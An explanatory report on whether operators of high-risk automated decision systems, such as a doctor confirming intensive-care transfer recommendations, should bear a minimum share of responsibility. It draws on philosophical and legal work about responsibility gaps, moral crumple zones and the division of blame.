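# Minimum human responsibility in high-risk automated decisions

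## What a minimum human share of responsibility means

Hospitals, welfare offices and armed forces use software to recommend or make decisions where a mistake can do serious harm. When a mistake happens, someone has to work out how much responsibility the system's operator bears. A responsibility floor is a rule that sets a minimum for the operator's responsibility in advance. The minimum applies to a given class of decisions, however much of the work the machine does. One motive for such a rule is the fear of a responsibility gap, a harm for which it seems someone should be responsible, but no one meets the conditions for responsibility.

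Rules that require a person to review a case or make the final decision are common, but they rarely set a percentage of responsibility. A general minimum, such as always assigning the operator at least 20%, is a proposal, and "responsibility floor" is not an established legal term. The percentage also means little unless its author specifies which kind of responsibility it measures, because the word covers several things that can belong to different people.

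### The intensive-care case

The running example in this report, including its numbers, is invented. A hospital has a system that monitors ward patients whose condition is getting worse. For each patient, the system recommends either a transfer to intensive care or a stay on the ward, and it recommends transfer for 30% of them. A doctor must confirm or reverse every recommendation, and reverses 5% of the transfer recommendations and 5% of the stay recommendations.

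Out of 1,000 patients, the system recommends transferring 300 to intensive care and keeping 700 on the ward. The doctor reverses 15 of the transfer recommendations and 35 of the ward recommendations, so 320 patients go to intensive care and 680 stay on the ward. The doctor is the operator, the person who uses or supervises the system when the decision is made. The hospital is the deployer, which puts the system to use and employs the operator. The company that built the system is the developer.

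One patient should have gone to intensive care, but the system recommended the ward, the doctor confirmed this, and the patient died. In version A, the patient's chart shows warning signs that the doctor could have seen. In version B, the error lies in data that the doctor could not see.

### Kinds of responsibility

The word "responsible" can refer to a person's job, their role in causing something, or their mental capacity. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated these senses with a story about a drunken sea captain, which the encyclopedia article *Responsibility* retells. As captain, the man was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship. There were rumours that he was insane, but the doctors thought he was responsible for his actions.

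*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) starts from Hart's list and separates causal, role, legal and moral responsibility. Causal responsibility concerns whether, and how far, someone's action or omission made a difference to an outcome. The paper uses a threshold test, under which an action counts as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that together were sufficient for the outcome. If intensive care would have saved the patient, the doctor's confirmation and the system's bad recommendation each pass this test in both versions. The test gives a yes or no for each candidate, which is enough for an accident inquiry, but a percentage floor needs a graded measure.

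Role responsibility consists of the tasks and duties that come with a position. The doctor's duty to review each recommendation existed before anything went wrong. Porter and colleagues propose that a fair assignment of such a duty is clear, suits the context, is achievable in practice and does not conflict with the person's other duties. A duty to review charts could meet these conditions. A duty to catch every system error would not be achievable, because version B contains an error that no amount of diligence at the bedside would have revealed.

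Legal responsibility, or liability, is the duty to pay or be punished for harm. In common-law countries, people usually seek compensation under the law of negligence. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty. The family in version A can point to the missed warning signs as a breach. In version B, they would struggle to find a breach by the doctor and would look instead to the hospital or the developer.

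In Porter and colleagues' account, a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if they were a cause of it, could in practice have acted otherwise, and could foresee the consequences reasonably well. To be blamed, the person must also have fallen short of a duty or an expected standard of care. The doctor in version A probably meets all these conditions, unless the shift left no time to open the chart. The doctor in version B could have reversed the recommendation but had no reason to, and so does not meet the foresight condition.

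Accountability is the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can impose consequences. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, treats the obligation to give reasons as a separate dimension of responsibility, alongside liability and the duty to look after a task. The doctor owes an explanation in both versions, whether or not they are to blame. However, Buddeberg points out that where nobody can understand how an AI system reached its conclusion, the human intermediary cannot justify the result and can at best explain why people used the system.

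One person or body can have one kind of responsibility without another. Suppose a court finds the doctor in version A negligent. The hospital may then have to pay, even if its own training, staffing and purchasing were faultless, because the law commonly holds employers liable for wrongs their employees commit at work. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical AI, makes the general point that such vicarious responsibility does not require a causal contribution. The doctor in version B is in roughly the opposite position, being a cause of the death but not to blame for it.

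A floor that confuses these kinds of responsibility can make people liable when they have done nothing wrong. In an earlier version of their paper, Porter and colleagues criticise UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which says that responsibility and liability should "always" be attributable to people according to their role in the life cycle of the system. They argue that holding a role is necessary for liability but not sufficient, since harm can occur without any role-holder having done something wrong. A floor modelled on UNESCO's recommendation would make the doctor in version B liable as well as the doctor in version A.

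Whether an AI system can hold a share also depends on the kind of responsibility. Porter and colleagues argue that a system can be a cause and can have tasks, but cannot be liable or blameworthy because it is neither a legal person nor a moral agent. Organisations can be liable and blameworthy. The system might therefore bear 80% of the causal responsibility and the doctor 20%, but people and organisations would have to pay all of the damages.

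### In the loop and on the loop

A system with a human in the loop acts only with that person's approval, while a system with a human on the loop acts unless the person stops it. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the required approval to a gate and the power to intervene to a switch. They think the two arrangements differ in kind and that the usual scales of automation make the difference look like one of degree. For example, a widely used scale from 2000 puts a computer that acts if the human approves at level 5 and one that allows the human a limited time to veto at level 6.

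The doctor in the intensive-care case is in the loop because no recommendation becomes a decision until the doctor has dealt with it. If the hospital let each recommendation take effect after ten minutes unless the doctor objected, the doctor would be on the loop instead.

Whether the doctor is a gate or a switch depends on what counts as a decision. A patient stays on the ward if the doctor confirms a ward recommendation, but also if nobody decides anything. Someone interested only in which bed the patient occupies could therefore call the doctor a gate for transfers and merely a switch for stays. Baum and Laux allow for one person to have different roles for different functions. In their example of a partly automated car, the driver must confirm lane changes, can override the choice of route, and cannot interrupt emergency braking. A rule for the hospital would therefore have to state that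 leaving a patient on the ward is a decision that needs approval, or it might not cover the decision that killed the patient.

People on the loop can have very different degrees of control. Someone watching a live dashboard can stop the current decision, while someone who reads the logs once a week can only change how the system treats later patients. Baum and Laux count both as on the loop, so a weekly review would satisfy a rule that required only a human on the loop, even though it comes too late to help a patient who has already died.

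Baum and Laux argue that a well-prepared overseer with the information and authority to step in may catch more than a human in the loop who has to click "approve" on every case, because that person may do so without any real judgement. They reserve the term "human overseer" for someone systematically prepared to monitor the system and able to intervene to reduce its risks substantially.

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, reach a related result by calculation. They model a weapon system whose operator can always overrule the machine's classification of a target. The operator's computed share of influence over the outcome is the same whether the operator must act to permit an attack or to prevent one, because either way the operator weighs the same information and has the final word. However, the model leaves out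 time and assumes a perfectly rational operator. A busy doctor with ten minutes to object may well let through a recommendation that the same doctor would have declined to sign, and the model does not estimate how often that happens.

### Three kinds of floor

A floor on involvement is the minimum that a human must do, such as deciding, reviewing or approving. In *AllotNet* (2026), a paper on software for allocating humanitarian aid, the system may build a queue of cases for human review but "may not reject anyone on its own". This floor covers only wrongful refusal, the error its designers fear most. A similar floor in the hospital would require a doctor to approve the 700 ward recommendations but could let the 300 transfers go ahead unreviewed. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) proposes a floor that rises with risk. Routine tasks could run without people, moderate-risk tasks would need supervision,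 and in high-risk operations such as robotic surgery the AI would only support a human who makes the final decision.

Governments already require minimum levels of human involvement. Canada's directive on automated decisions, quoted in *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (2023), includes a requirement that a human make the final decision, and the EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. Organisations can also set their own minimums. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), written for small and medium-sized companies, describes a "Human Responsibility Core" of eight elements that stay with people, including setting goals, approving results, handling exceptions and bearing liability. The core is defined by whole functions rather than percentages.

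A floor on contribution sets a minimum for how much the human measurably influences outcomes. It relies on a measure such as the one Douer and Meyer propose, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives the fraction of variation in outcomes that the machine's actions don't explain. If the doctor confirmed every recommendation, anyone who knew the recommendation would know the outcome, and the doctor's share would be 0. Reversing 5% of the recommendations raises that share above 0.

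The reason for wanting a second kind of floor is that involvement does not guarantee influence. In Douer and Meyer's model, the operator's share approaches zero as the machine becomes much better than the operator at telling targets from non-targets, provided the two put the same value on hits and mistakes. The operator still makes the final decision but has less and less reason to depart from the machine's advice. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) concludes that demands to keep a human in the loop of advanced weapons can be misleading and even futile, since the human's comparative share will probably be minimal. This is a fair objection to treating involvement as proof of influence, but it does not show that more influence would be better. A doctor who reversed a random 5% of recommendations would have the same measured share as one who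 reversed the worst 5%.

A liability floor sets the minimum share of damages or sanctions that the human bears. With a floor of 20% and damages of €1 million, the doctor or the doctor's insurer would owe at least €200,000. If the floor applied whatever the facts, the doctor would owe that sum in version B too. The doctor would then become what the literature calls a moral crumple zone, a human who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having little control over it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) warns that arrangements with a human in the loop can fail for reasons outside that human's control, and calls for the law to assign responsibility in a way that avoids scapegoating.

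A doctor can meet one of these floors without meeting the others. One who signs every recommendation unread meets a floor on involvement that requires only a signature, and could be liable for the death in version A, but contributes nothing measurable. A doctor who reverses many recommendations for good reasons contributes a great deal and may never owe damages.

*The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) contains the formal requirement closest to a percentage floor. It divides responsibility for an outcome among all the people and AI agents involved, in shares that add up to 1, and requires at least one participant's share to reach a fixed threshold. This rules out arrangements in which no one has a substantial share, such as 100 participants with 1% each. An AI agent's share can meet the threshold, so the requirement does not guarantee a minimum share for humans.

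Their model also sets a ceiling on each participant's share, which can conflict with any floor. A share may not exceed the probability that the participant could have given to the outcome, based on what they knew when they acted. Tibebu and Shemtaga prove from this and their other assumptions that when people and highly autonomous AI agents influence one another in a circle, the permitted shares can add up to less than 1. If three participants each have a ceiling of 0.2, they can bear at most 0.6 of the responsibility, leaving 0.4 unassigned. The ceiling is stricter than ordinary legal thinking, where reasonably foreseeable harm can bring full liability even if it was unlikely. Still, it makes the difficulty with version B precise. If the information in front of the doctor implied a 2% chance of death on the ward, the doctor's share could be at most 2%, but a floor of 20% would require ten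 times that.

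## Deciding whether to reserve a minimum for the operator

A rule that could hold a doctor responsible for an error they could not have detected at the bedside needs a good justification. Defenders of a minimum can argue that without one, nobody would answer for the harm, operators would take less care, patients would lose something they deserve, or institutions could avoid responsibility by blaming the machine. Most writers who developed these arguments did not have a fixed share of responsibility in mind, and the arguments often support something narrower.

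### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires them to know the relevant facts and be able to choose between alternatives. Someone who has the manual of an ordinary machine knows how it will behave, and so takes over control and responsibility from the manufacturer. For example, the person who lights a candle is responsible if it burns down a house, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

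A machine that keeps learning while in use upsets this arrangement, because neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that learns from its own camera images which terrain is easy to cross, and then drives into a hole. The operator did not steer it there, and the programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and the rover collected the misleading images after landing. Nobody therefore had enough control to be responsible for the accident.

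An argument from this gap to a responsibility floor would run as follows:

1. When a decision does serious harm, someone should answer for it.
2. The machine cannot answer for it.
3. Unless a rule reserves a share for the operator, no person will answer for it either.
4. So a rule should reserve a share for the operator.

Matthias's own principle rules out the last step. If nobody has enough control to be responsible, neither does the operator, and Matthias calls it an injustice to hold people responsible for machines they could not sufficiently control. In a footnote, Matthias considers having a human expert verify each machine diagnosis and assume responsibility for it, but rejects this because the developers built the diagnostic system for places that have no expert. That objection does not apply to the hospital, which has a doctor on duty. However, Matthias also thinks that nobody can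 supervise a machine that has an informational advantage over its operator, which is roughly the situation in version B.

Robert Sparrow's 2007 version of the argument concerned autonomous weapons. According to *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022), Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons, because a just war requires someone to be responsible for what happens in it. Giving a nominal share of responsibility to a soldier who could not control the weapon would not meet his objection.

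Machines might be able to answer for harm in the limited sense of having assets seized to pay for it. Under maritime law, a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for damage, which helps when the owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) suggests that courts could treat some AI agents similarly and seize their operating funds. Its main example is an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. The hospital's system, by contrast, has an owner and a developer whom the family can sue, and seizing its budget would not give the family an explanation.

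Other critics deny that there is a responsibility gap. Daniel Tigard, in Danaher's summary, argues that if investigators can trace the harm to a person, that person is responsible, and if they cannot, the demand for someone to blame is mistaken. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, is also more optimistic than those who fear gaps. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems do not necessarily create a gap and that a gap would not necessarily be a problem, while Kiener (2025), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI produces an abundance of responsibility instead.

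Much of this disagreement is about how much control responsibility requires. Himmelreich and Köhler distinguish strong control, which is full and direct, from weak control, which can be partial or indirect. Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, argues that weak control is enough for blame. Khomkhunsorn also accepts that nobody is to blame when harm results from an accident beyond anyone's control, without intent, negligence or recklessness, as when a pedestrian runs in front of a careful driver.

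The doctor in version B seems blameless even if weak control is enough, because the power to reverse a decision gives little control to someone who has no reason to use it. The hospital may be to blame, because it chose a system it knew would miss some patients, although it could not know which ones. Matthias thinks such statistical knowledge does not settle who is responsible for a particular error, whereas Khomkhunsorn thinks people who deploy AI where lives are at risk can generally foresee enough to be responsible. If Khomkhunsorn is right, someone at the hospital or the developer may well be to blame for the death.

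Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, argue that responsibility gaps exist, using a case that falls between version A and version B. A radiologist suspects that a tumour is malignant. A system with a better record than the radiologist's confidently diagnoses it as benign, so the radiologist defers to the system and does not recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, and the patient dies. Like the doctor in version A, the radiologist could see evidence of the danger, but also had good reason to trust the system.

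Some critics would say there is no gap here because the radiologist met the accepted standard of care. Lang and colleagues reply that this assumes the standard settles the moral question. Others would trace the death to the radiologist, who chose to defer. Lang and colleagues answer that causing a harm is not enough for moral responsibility, and that working jointly with a machine is a reason not to put all the blame on the human. This second reply counts against blaming the radiologist for everything, but it does not support reserving a minimum for the operator, since Lang and colleagues agree that the radiologist does not deserve blame for whatever falls in the gap.

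The gap argument therefore does not justify a minimum share of blame. An operator who is at fault already deserves blame, and a rule cannot make a faultless operator deserve it. It is also hard to make a clear case for dividing blame among the parties in any particular proportion (Blog of the American Philosophical Association, 2023), and setting a minimum percentage would not provide one.

When an automated decision causes harm, there may be no one to blame. Danaher cites a report for the European Commission that also lists the lack of anyone to account publicly for the harm or to pay for it. The hospital or its insurer can pay without taking money from the doctor. It is harder for someone else to explain the decision, because only the doctor knows why they confirmed the recommendation.

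### Whether answerability makes operators more careful

Khomkhunsorn thinks this lack of accountability is a more serious problem than any lack of people to blame. Operators who rely heavily on a system may stop seeing its results as their own, and so feel no duty to explain or justify them. Operators may pay more attention to each decision if they know in advance that they will have to answer for it.

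A floor can prevent harm in this way only if the operator's care affects the outcome, the prospect of answering for the decision increases that care, and the floor adds something to the law and professional discipline that operators already face. Khomkhunsorn supports the link between blame and care by arguing that people have a reason to follow norms if breaking them brings blame. Lang and colleagues warn that clinicians who refuse to take responsibility may become complacent and review decisions only as a formality. Both claims are plausible, but they rest on argument rather than experiments.

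In version A, a few minutes with the chart might have saved the patient. In version B, a penalty could not have prevented the death, but it could lead the doctor to send more patients to intensive care for fear of being blamed for deaths on the ward. If the doctor then reversed 135 ward recommendations instead of 35, another 100 patients would go to intensive care, and many of them might not need it.

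Setting a minimum responsibility for doctors to encourage independent judgement could also discourage it. If colleagues and courts regard following the system as the safe choice, a doctor who wants to avoid trouble will follow it more often, even when the patient's chart gives reason for doubt.

A defender of the floor could reply that the rule should penalise leaving the chart unopened, whatever happens to the patient. If the penalty outweighs the time saved by not checking, this keeps the incentive to check and removes most of the reason to transfer patients defensively. But such a rule is close to ordinary negligence, except that a doctor could breach it without causing harm. It would add most for operators who currently face few consequences. These may include a benefits official whose employer pays all damages, but probably not a doctor who can lose a licence.

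### The moral weight of a decision

A patient may deserve a human decision even if the system is right. *Bearing the Moral Weight* (Susienka, 2026) bases this claim on recognition respect, the respect people deserve simply as human moral agents. Susienka argues that when a decision will change someone's life, this respect requires a person who understands what is at stake for that individual, makes the decision their own and communicates it. An AI system cannot do this because it lacks self-consciousness and does not share human vulnerability. The duty is especially clear where a relationship already exists, as between a doctor and a patient or a judge and a defendant.

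Better software would not weaken this argument, but acting on it would then do patients more harm. If the system became so accurate that most of the doctor's reversals were mistakes, a patient might reasonably care more about surviving than about receiving a doctor's considered judgement. Susienka accepts that using the machine may sometimes be the best option overall, and that people who have suffered biased treatment may prefer it, but claims that something is lost even then. Susienka leaves it to public debate to settle which decisions should carry a right to a human decision.

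Susienka goes too far here in objecting that AI systems judge people by data about others and in claiming that probability gives no information about an individual case. Doctors rely on data about other patients too, and a 40% risk of death on the ward is a much better reason to transfer someone than a 2% risk. But a doctor can also consider facts about this patient that the data leave out.

The argument also depends on the operator having time to think. Susienka sets aside autonomous weapons and vehicles, where people often cannot take back control quickly enough, and focuses on less urgent decisions. Transfers to intensive care fall in between. A doctor with 30 recommendations to clear in an hour has two minutes for each, which is enough to sign but hardly enough to consider what the decision means for the patient.

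Having a person check the machine's output and sign the paperwork may therefore not be enough, and Susienka doubts that such reviewers would often override the system. But a person can take a decision seriously without changing it. A doctor who reads every chart, agrees with every recommendation and explains each one to the family seems to give patients what Susienka thinks they deserve, even though that doctor's contribution would be zero on Douer and Meyer's measure.

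### Institutions that hide behind the machine

When a hospital blames its system for a death, it leaves out its own decisions to buy the system and to set how many recommendations each doctor would review. Lang and colleagues use the term "agency laundering" for cases in which people have already made a decision, hand its execution to a machine and then claim a clean conscience. They discuss Ezio Di Nucci's view that people keep responsibility for what they delegate. If clinicians let software allocate scarce resources by a weighted lottery, they are as responsible for the result as if they had thrown darts at a board weighted the same way. In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) similarly worries that developers can accept praise for their systems while deflecting demands to remedy the harm those systems cause.

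A minimum would attach the operator's name to every decision, so nobody could say that the machine alone was responsible. But if the law reserved 20% for the doctor, the hospital's managers could blame the doctor where they used to blame the system. The hospital's liability for its employees' wrongs would not prevent this in version B, because the doctor has done nothing wrong.

A rule aimed at the hospital would deal with the problem more directly. The hospital could be required to pay compensation and explain how it chose, tested and staffed the system, whether or not a doctor made a mistake. Requiring a minimum role for the operator could still help if it gave the operator real power. If no recommendation could take effect without approval, a doctor who distrusted the system could refuse to approve one and record the reasons, so managers could not later claim that nobody had warned them.

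### Responsibility without control

The main objection to a minimum is that it can make people responsible for things they could not control. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the operator takes the blame, which protects the system and the organisations behind it. Critics have applied the idea to the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, where an Uber test car killed a pedestrian and prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company.

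An organisation can create a moral crumple zone without meaning to by asking someone to check a system that is usually right. Most checks find nothing, while overriding the system takes time and invites questions, so the person intervenes less and less. When the system makes a serious error, that person's approval is on file, and their failure to notice is easier to describe than a fault in the data. Karen Yeung, in a Council of Europe study that Susienka quotes, calls people in this position "largely totemic humans whose central role becomes soaking up fault".

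An unconditional floor on liability would build this unfairness into the law. Defenders of the floor could exempt operators who lacked the information, time or authority to prevent the harm. That would meet the objection but remove much of the point of setting a minimum in advance, because the inquiry would still have to establish what the doctor knew and could have done. Even so, the rule could assign the burden of proof, for example by requiring the hospital to show that the doctor had real control before passing on any of the damages.

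### Gaps worth having

Danaher questions whether it is always good for a person to be responsible. Some choices are tragic: two obligations conflict, neither cancels the other, and any decision leaves a moral stain. Danaher's example is a doctor who has the time and resources to save only one of two patients, an 80-year-old or a 50-year-old. People can tell themselves that such a choice was not really tragic, hand it to someone else, or make it and live with the consequences. Handing it to another person moves the burden onto them, but a machine has no conscience to burden. Danaher concludes that delegating tragic choices to machines can be worthwhile, and that society has to accept some responsibility gaps to get this benefit.

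Some philosophers deny that tragic choices exist. One argument is that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, so the doctor has no duty to save both patients. Another is that comparing the consequences, such as the years of healthy life each patient would gain, shows which one to save. Danaher replies that the conflict still feels real after such reasoning. That feeling is better evidence of how people experience the choice than of whether they have failed in a duty. But the experience may be enough for Danaher's purpose, because delegation would relieve the burden the doctor feels.

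Susienka, by contrast, thinks that people who make life-changing decisions about others should be emotionally affected by them. The doctor's distress could both harm the doctor and show respect for the patient. If so, whether to spare the doctor depends on how severe the distress is and how much patients value having someone feel it.

Danaher claims only that some gaps are welcome, and the one in version B does not seem to be among them. The system got the facts wrong about a patient who needed intensive care, and nothing in the example suggests that someone else would have had to go without it. The argument would apply if the hospital had only 300 places for the 320 patients selected for transfer, since someone would then have to choose which 20 to leave on the ward. The hospital could spare the doctor that choice by letting the system apply an agreed ranking, although whoever agreed on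 the ranking should still have to defend it. The argument also does not show that the families should go without compensation. As a legal scholar notes in a review for Jotwell, Danaher is more concerned with moral responsibility than legal liability.

### Taking responsibility without being to blame

A minimum share of responsibility might not be unfair to operators who agree to it. In 2015, Champagne and Tonkens proposed that military commanders accept responsibility in advance for whatever the autonomous weapons under their command do, as a condition of the job. A hospital could similarly ask doctors to sign a clause accepting blame for every recommendation they confirm.

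In a 2022 paper, Kiener argued that this cannot work. Blame implies fault, so agreeing to accept blame adds nothing if the person is at fault and has no effect if they are not. The agreement also gives the commander little control, because it comes before anyone knows what the weapons will do. The same is true of a doctor who signs the clause on the first day of a job. In version B, the clause might expose the doctor to a claim for money, but it would not make them blameworthy.

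Kiener thinks people can instead take on a duty to answer for a harm, much as they take on duties by making promises. They would owe the people affected an explanation, and perhaps an apology and steps to prevent it from happening again. Only someone involved in the harm can do this, because an apology from a stranger would mean little. The doctor in version B was involved, so they can tell the family what the chart showed and why they confirmed the recommendation, and can apologize without saying they were negligent. Since not everyone will volunteer, Kiener would allow answerability, unlike blame, to be a condition of certain jobs.

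Lang and colleagues build on this idea but divide the work. Hospitals and clinicians would explain the system's role to patients and answer for past harm, while developers would try to anticipate errors and stop them from recurring. They argue that because everyone involved knowingly chose a system whose workings they could not understand, refusing these tasks would be wrong, although not blameworthy. This reasoning fits the developer and the hospital's managers in version B better than it fits the doctor, who may have had no say in the purchase.

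A family might also treat the doctor's apology as an admission of wrongdoing and sue. Lang and colleagues reply that a more accurate system should reduce errors overall and so should not leave clinicians worse off. That may be true of doctors as a group, but a doctor who apologises could still be sued.

Goetze argues that people can have such duties without agreeing to them. The duties come from moral entanglement, which arises when it is unclear where a person's own agency ends and the behaviour of someone or something else begins. If a child pours hot gravy over a cousin, the parents should apologise and help to clean up, even though they did not pour it. Goetze also uses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who kills a child without being at fault but should still feel a special kind of regret and want to make amends. Goetze applies the idea mainly to developers, whose choices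 of training data and goals shape what a system does, but also to the people who deploy and use it.

Much like the lorry driver, the doctor in version B took the last human step before the death and may go on wondering what they could have done differently. This seems a good reason for them to apologise, explain what happened and help the family, whether or not they volunteered. However, Goetze's account would be awkward to write into a rule, because the strength of the duty depends on how important the role is to the person's identity. A doctor who cared less about being a doctor would owe the family less, so a workable rule would have to attach the duty to the job. The account also does not show that the doctor should pay a share of the damages. Goetze mentions compensation as one possible way to make amends, but treats legal liability as a separate question.

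### Which kind of floor the arguments support

The need for someone to answer for a decision supports a minimum level of operator involvement that includes a duty to explain. This duty can apply even in version B, because it does not imply fault. But operators can explain a decision only if they know something about it. An operator who approves hundreds of cases an hour may remember nothing about any of them, and the duty should then fall on the deployer, which designed the job that way.

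Susienka's argument supports a more demanding minimum for the operator's involvement, but in fewer decisions. The stakes must be high, the operator should normally have an existing duty to the person affected, and there must be time to consider the individual case. If a hospital cannot give its doctors this time, having them sign off on decisions does not meet the requirement.

Encouraging care is the only one of these aims that could justify a minimum liability for the operator. It could do so only if the operator had the information, time and authority to prevent the harm, and existing penalties were too weak. Only version A could meet these conditions. The minimum would therefore have to apply only after someone had proved a breach of duty. For instance, a rule could make negligent operators bear at least 5% of the damages themselves, so that their employers could not pay everything.

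To stop institutions from avoiding responsibility by blaming the automated system, a rule should set a minimum on the deployer's liability rather than the operator's. If the rule also reserves a share for the operator, that share should not reduce what the deployer owes the people harmed, or the deployer will gain from having someone else to blame.

None of these arguments supports requiring a minimum contribution for its own sake. A doctor whose measured influence is close to zero may be approving recommendations without checking them, or may be checking carefully and agreeing with the system. A low figure can give the hospital a reason to find out which. If the hospital instead told the doctor to reverse more recommendations until the figure reached a set minimum, some patients would end up in the wrong place.

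## Deciding what the share is a share of

A rule that reserves "at least 20% of the responsibility" for the operator has no definite meaning until its author decides whether responsibility for a harm is a fixed total, so that a larger share for one person leaves less for everyone else. The author must also decide whether the 20% belongs to the operator alone or to people and organisations in general.

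### The share-of-the-total view

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, argues that the share-of-the-total view is mistaken. On this view, if five people bring something about together, each brings about a fifth of it. In his first example, floodwater has trapped a hundred miners, and the weight of four people on a platform will lift them out. Four people are ready to help. A fifth could join them, or could go elsewhere and save ten other people without help. On the share-of-the-total view, the fifth person should join the four, because joining counts as saving 20 lives. But the four can save the miners by themselves, so if the fifth joins them, ten people die unnecessarily.

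A defender of the view could subtract whatever the newcomer takes from the others' shares. Each of the four would have saved 25 lives without the newcomer and saves 20 with them, so the newcomer's net share is 20 minus four times five, or zero. This gives the right answer here, but not in another of Parfit's examples, where only four people can help, the rescue needs all of them, and one of them could instead save 50 people elsewhere. On the revised view, that person's share for joining is only 25 lives, so they should leave, even though leaving would save 50 fewer lives overall. To get this case right, the defender must also credit the person with the 75 lives that joining adds to the other three shares. Each rescuer then counts, by the same reasoning, as saving all 100 miners, so the credits are no longer shares of one total.

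Parfit is discussing how to decide what to do, not whom to blame afterwards, but a percentage floor could mislead operators in the same way. Suppose the doctor has a free hour and can either read charts, which would prevent one death on the ward, or do another task alone, which has a 40% chance of preventing one. A doctor who thinks of each ward death as 20% theirs might count reading the charts as saving a fifth of a life and choose the other task, although reading the charts would do two and a half times as much good. So a 20% share of the responsibility cannot mean that the doctor should give the decision only 20% of the care it needs.

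### Two people fully responsible for one harm

Parfit also imagines two people who shoot someone at the same time, when either bullet alone would have killed. Neither shooter changes the outcome, given the other shot, so Parfit says that neither individually harms the victim. He still thinks both act wrongly, because together they kill the victim. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) reports Eggleston's objection that this reasoning makes mere participation morally important and so conflicts with Parfit's reasons for rejecting the share-of-the-total view. But participation could matter without anyone having to divide the harm by the number of participants.

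Kiener's simpler answer is that each shooter is fully responsible for the death. He borrows the philosopher Michael Zimmerman's distinction between full and sole responsibility. The second shooter's presence does not excuse the first, so it cannot halve the first shooter's responsibility. The pie fallacy is the mistake of assuming that responsibility, like a pie, must be divided into smaller shares when more people are involved.

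Kiener also relies on the philosopher Alex Kaiserman's principle that a person's degree of responsibility for an outcome depends only on facts about that person, the outcome and the relation between them. Other people can change those facts. If the hospital had locked the doctor out of the patient's chart, the doctor would be less responsible for missing the warning signs, because they could not have looked. But the hospital's fault does not in itself make the doctor less responsible.

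On this view, percentages can still express degrees of responsibility, but they need not add up to 100. In version A, the doctor who ignored the chart might be 70% responsible and the hospital that never tested the system 90%. A floor of 20% would then set a minimum degree of responsibility for the operator without reducing the hospital's. If responsibility were a fixed total, the same floor would limit everyone else to a combined 80%.

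The choice also affects whether responsibility can disappear when many people take part. In Tibebu and Shemtaga's model, adding people can dilute responsibility only because the shares have a fixed total. If each person's degree of responsibility is independent of the others', extra participants do not dilute it, and no minimum is needed to prevent dilution.

Many people feel that each person is less responsible for a harm when more people take part in it, but this intuition is hard to defend. Bernstein mentions it in *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility*, about a case in which 100 assassins each press a button that would have been enough to kill the victim. The intuition implies that an assassin could become less guilty by recruiting others.

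### An abundance of responsible people

If responsibility is not a fixed total, many people can be responsible for a single harm. Kiener thinks this is the usual situation when AI causes harm, and calls it responsibility abundance. He means answerability rather than blame. On his account, people must answer for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and already had a duty to guard against harm of that type, even if they did nothing wrong. After a crash involving a self-driving car, these people could include the software engineers, testers, regulators, interface designers, safety consultants and the user. In version B, they could include the doctor, the managers who chose the system and the developer's engineers.

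Kiener treats answerability as a yes-or-no matter. A larger contribution may strengthen someone's obligation to answer, or make it appropriate to ask them first, but nobody is 20% answerable. A rule could require the doctor to explain the decision, but a percentage would add nothing to that requirement.

Kiener argues that abundance creates its own problem, because it is impractical to demand answers from everyone who contributed, and arbitrary and unjust to single out a few. A minimum share of responsibility for operators singles out the operator, in this case the doctor. The hospital could reply that the choice is not arbitrary, because only the doctor knows why they confirmed the recommendation. That is a good reason to ask the doctor about the confirmation, but it does not excuse the developer from explaining the error in the data.

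People who worry about a responsibility gap may object that they were looking for someone to blame, and that many blameless people who owe explanations do not fill the gap. Kiener replies that once people reliably answer for harms, it is unclear why anyone would also need blame, except where the answers reveal a fault. This reply is fairly persuasive in version B if nobody was at fault, but less so if the hospital has lost its records, because the family might hear from ten people and still not know whether any of them did something wrong.

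### Harm that comes from an interaction

Each of the two bullets would have killed on its own. Kiener thinks harm from AI more often comes from contributions that are dangerous only in combination. In his example, Carol designed software that speeds a car up when its sensors detect that the road is clear, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the car's owner, bought fuel-efficient tyres that grip poorly in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone.

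Bernstein explains why it is hard to assign shares in such cases. She compares the two shooters with another pair, whose victim is so hardy that it takes both bullets to kill him. If causing something means supplying the energy that brings it about, each of the second pair supplies only part of what is needed, and so seems less responsible than each of the first pair, whose bullets were each enough. If it means that the outcome would not have happened without the cause, each of the second pair seems more responsible, since either could have saved the victim by not firing. Bernstein finds no clear, principled rule for choosing between these concepts of causation. A law that reserved 20% of the causal responsibility for the operator would have to choose one.

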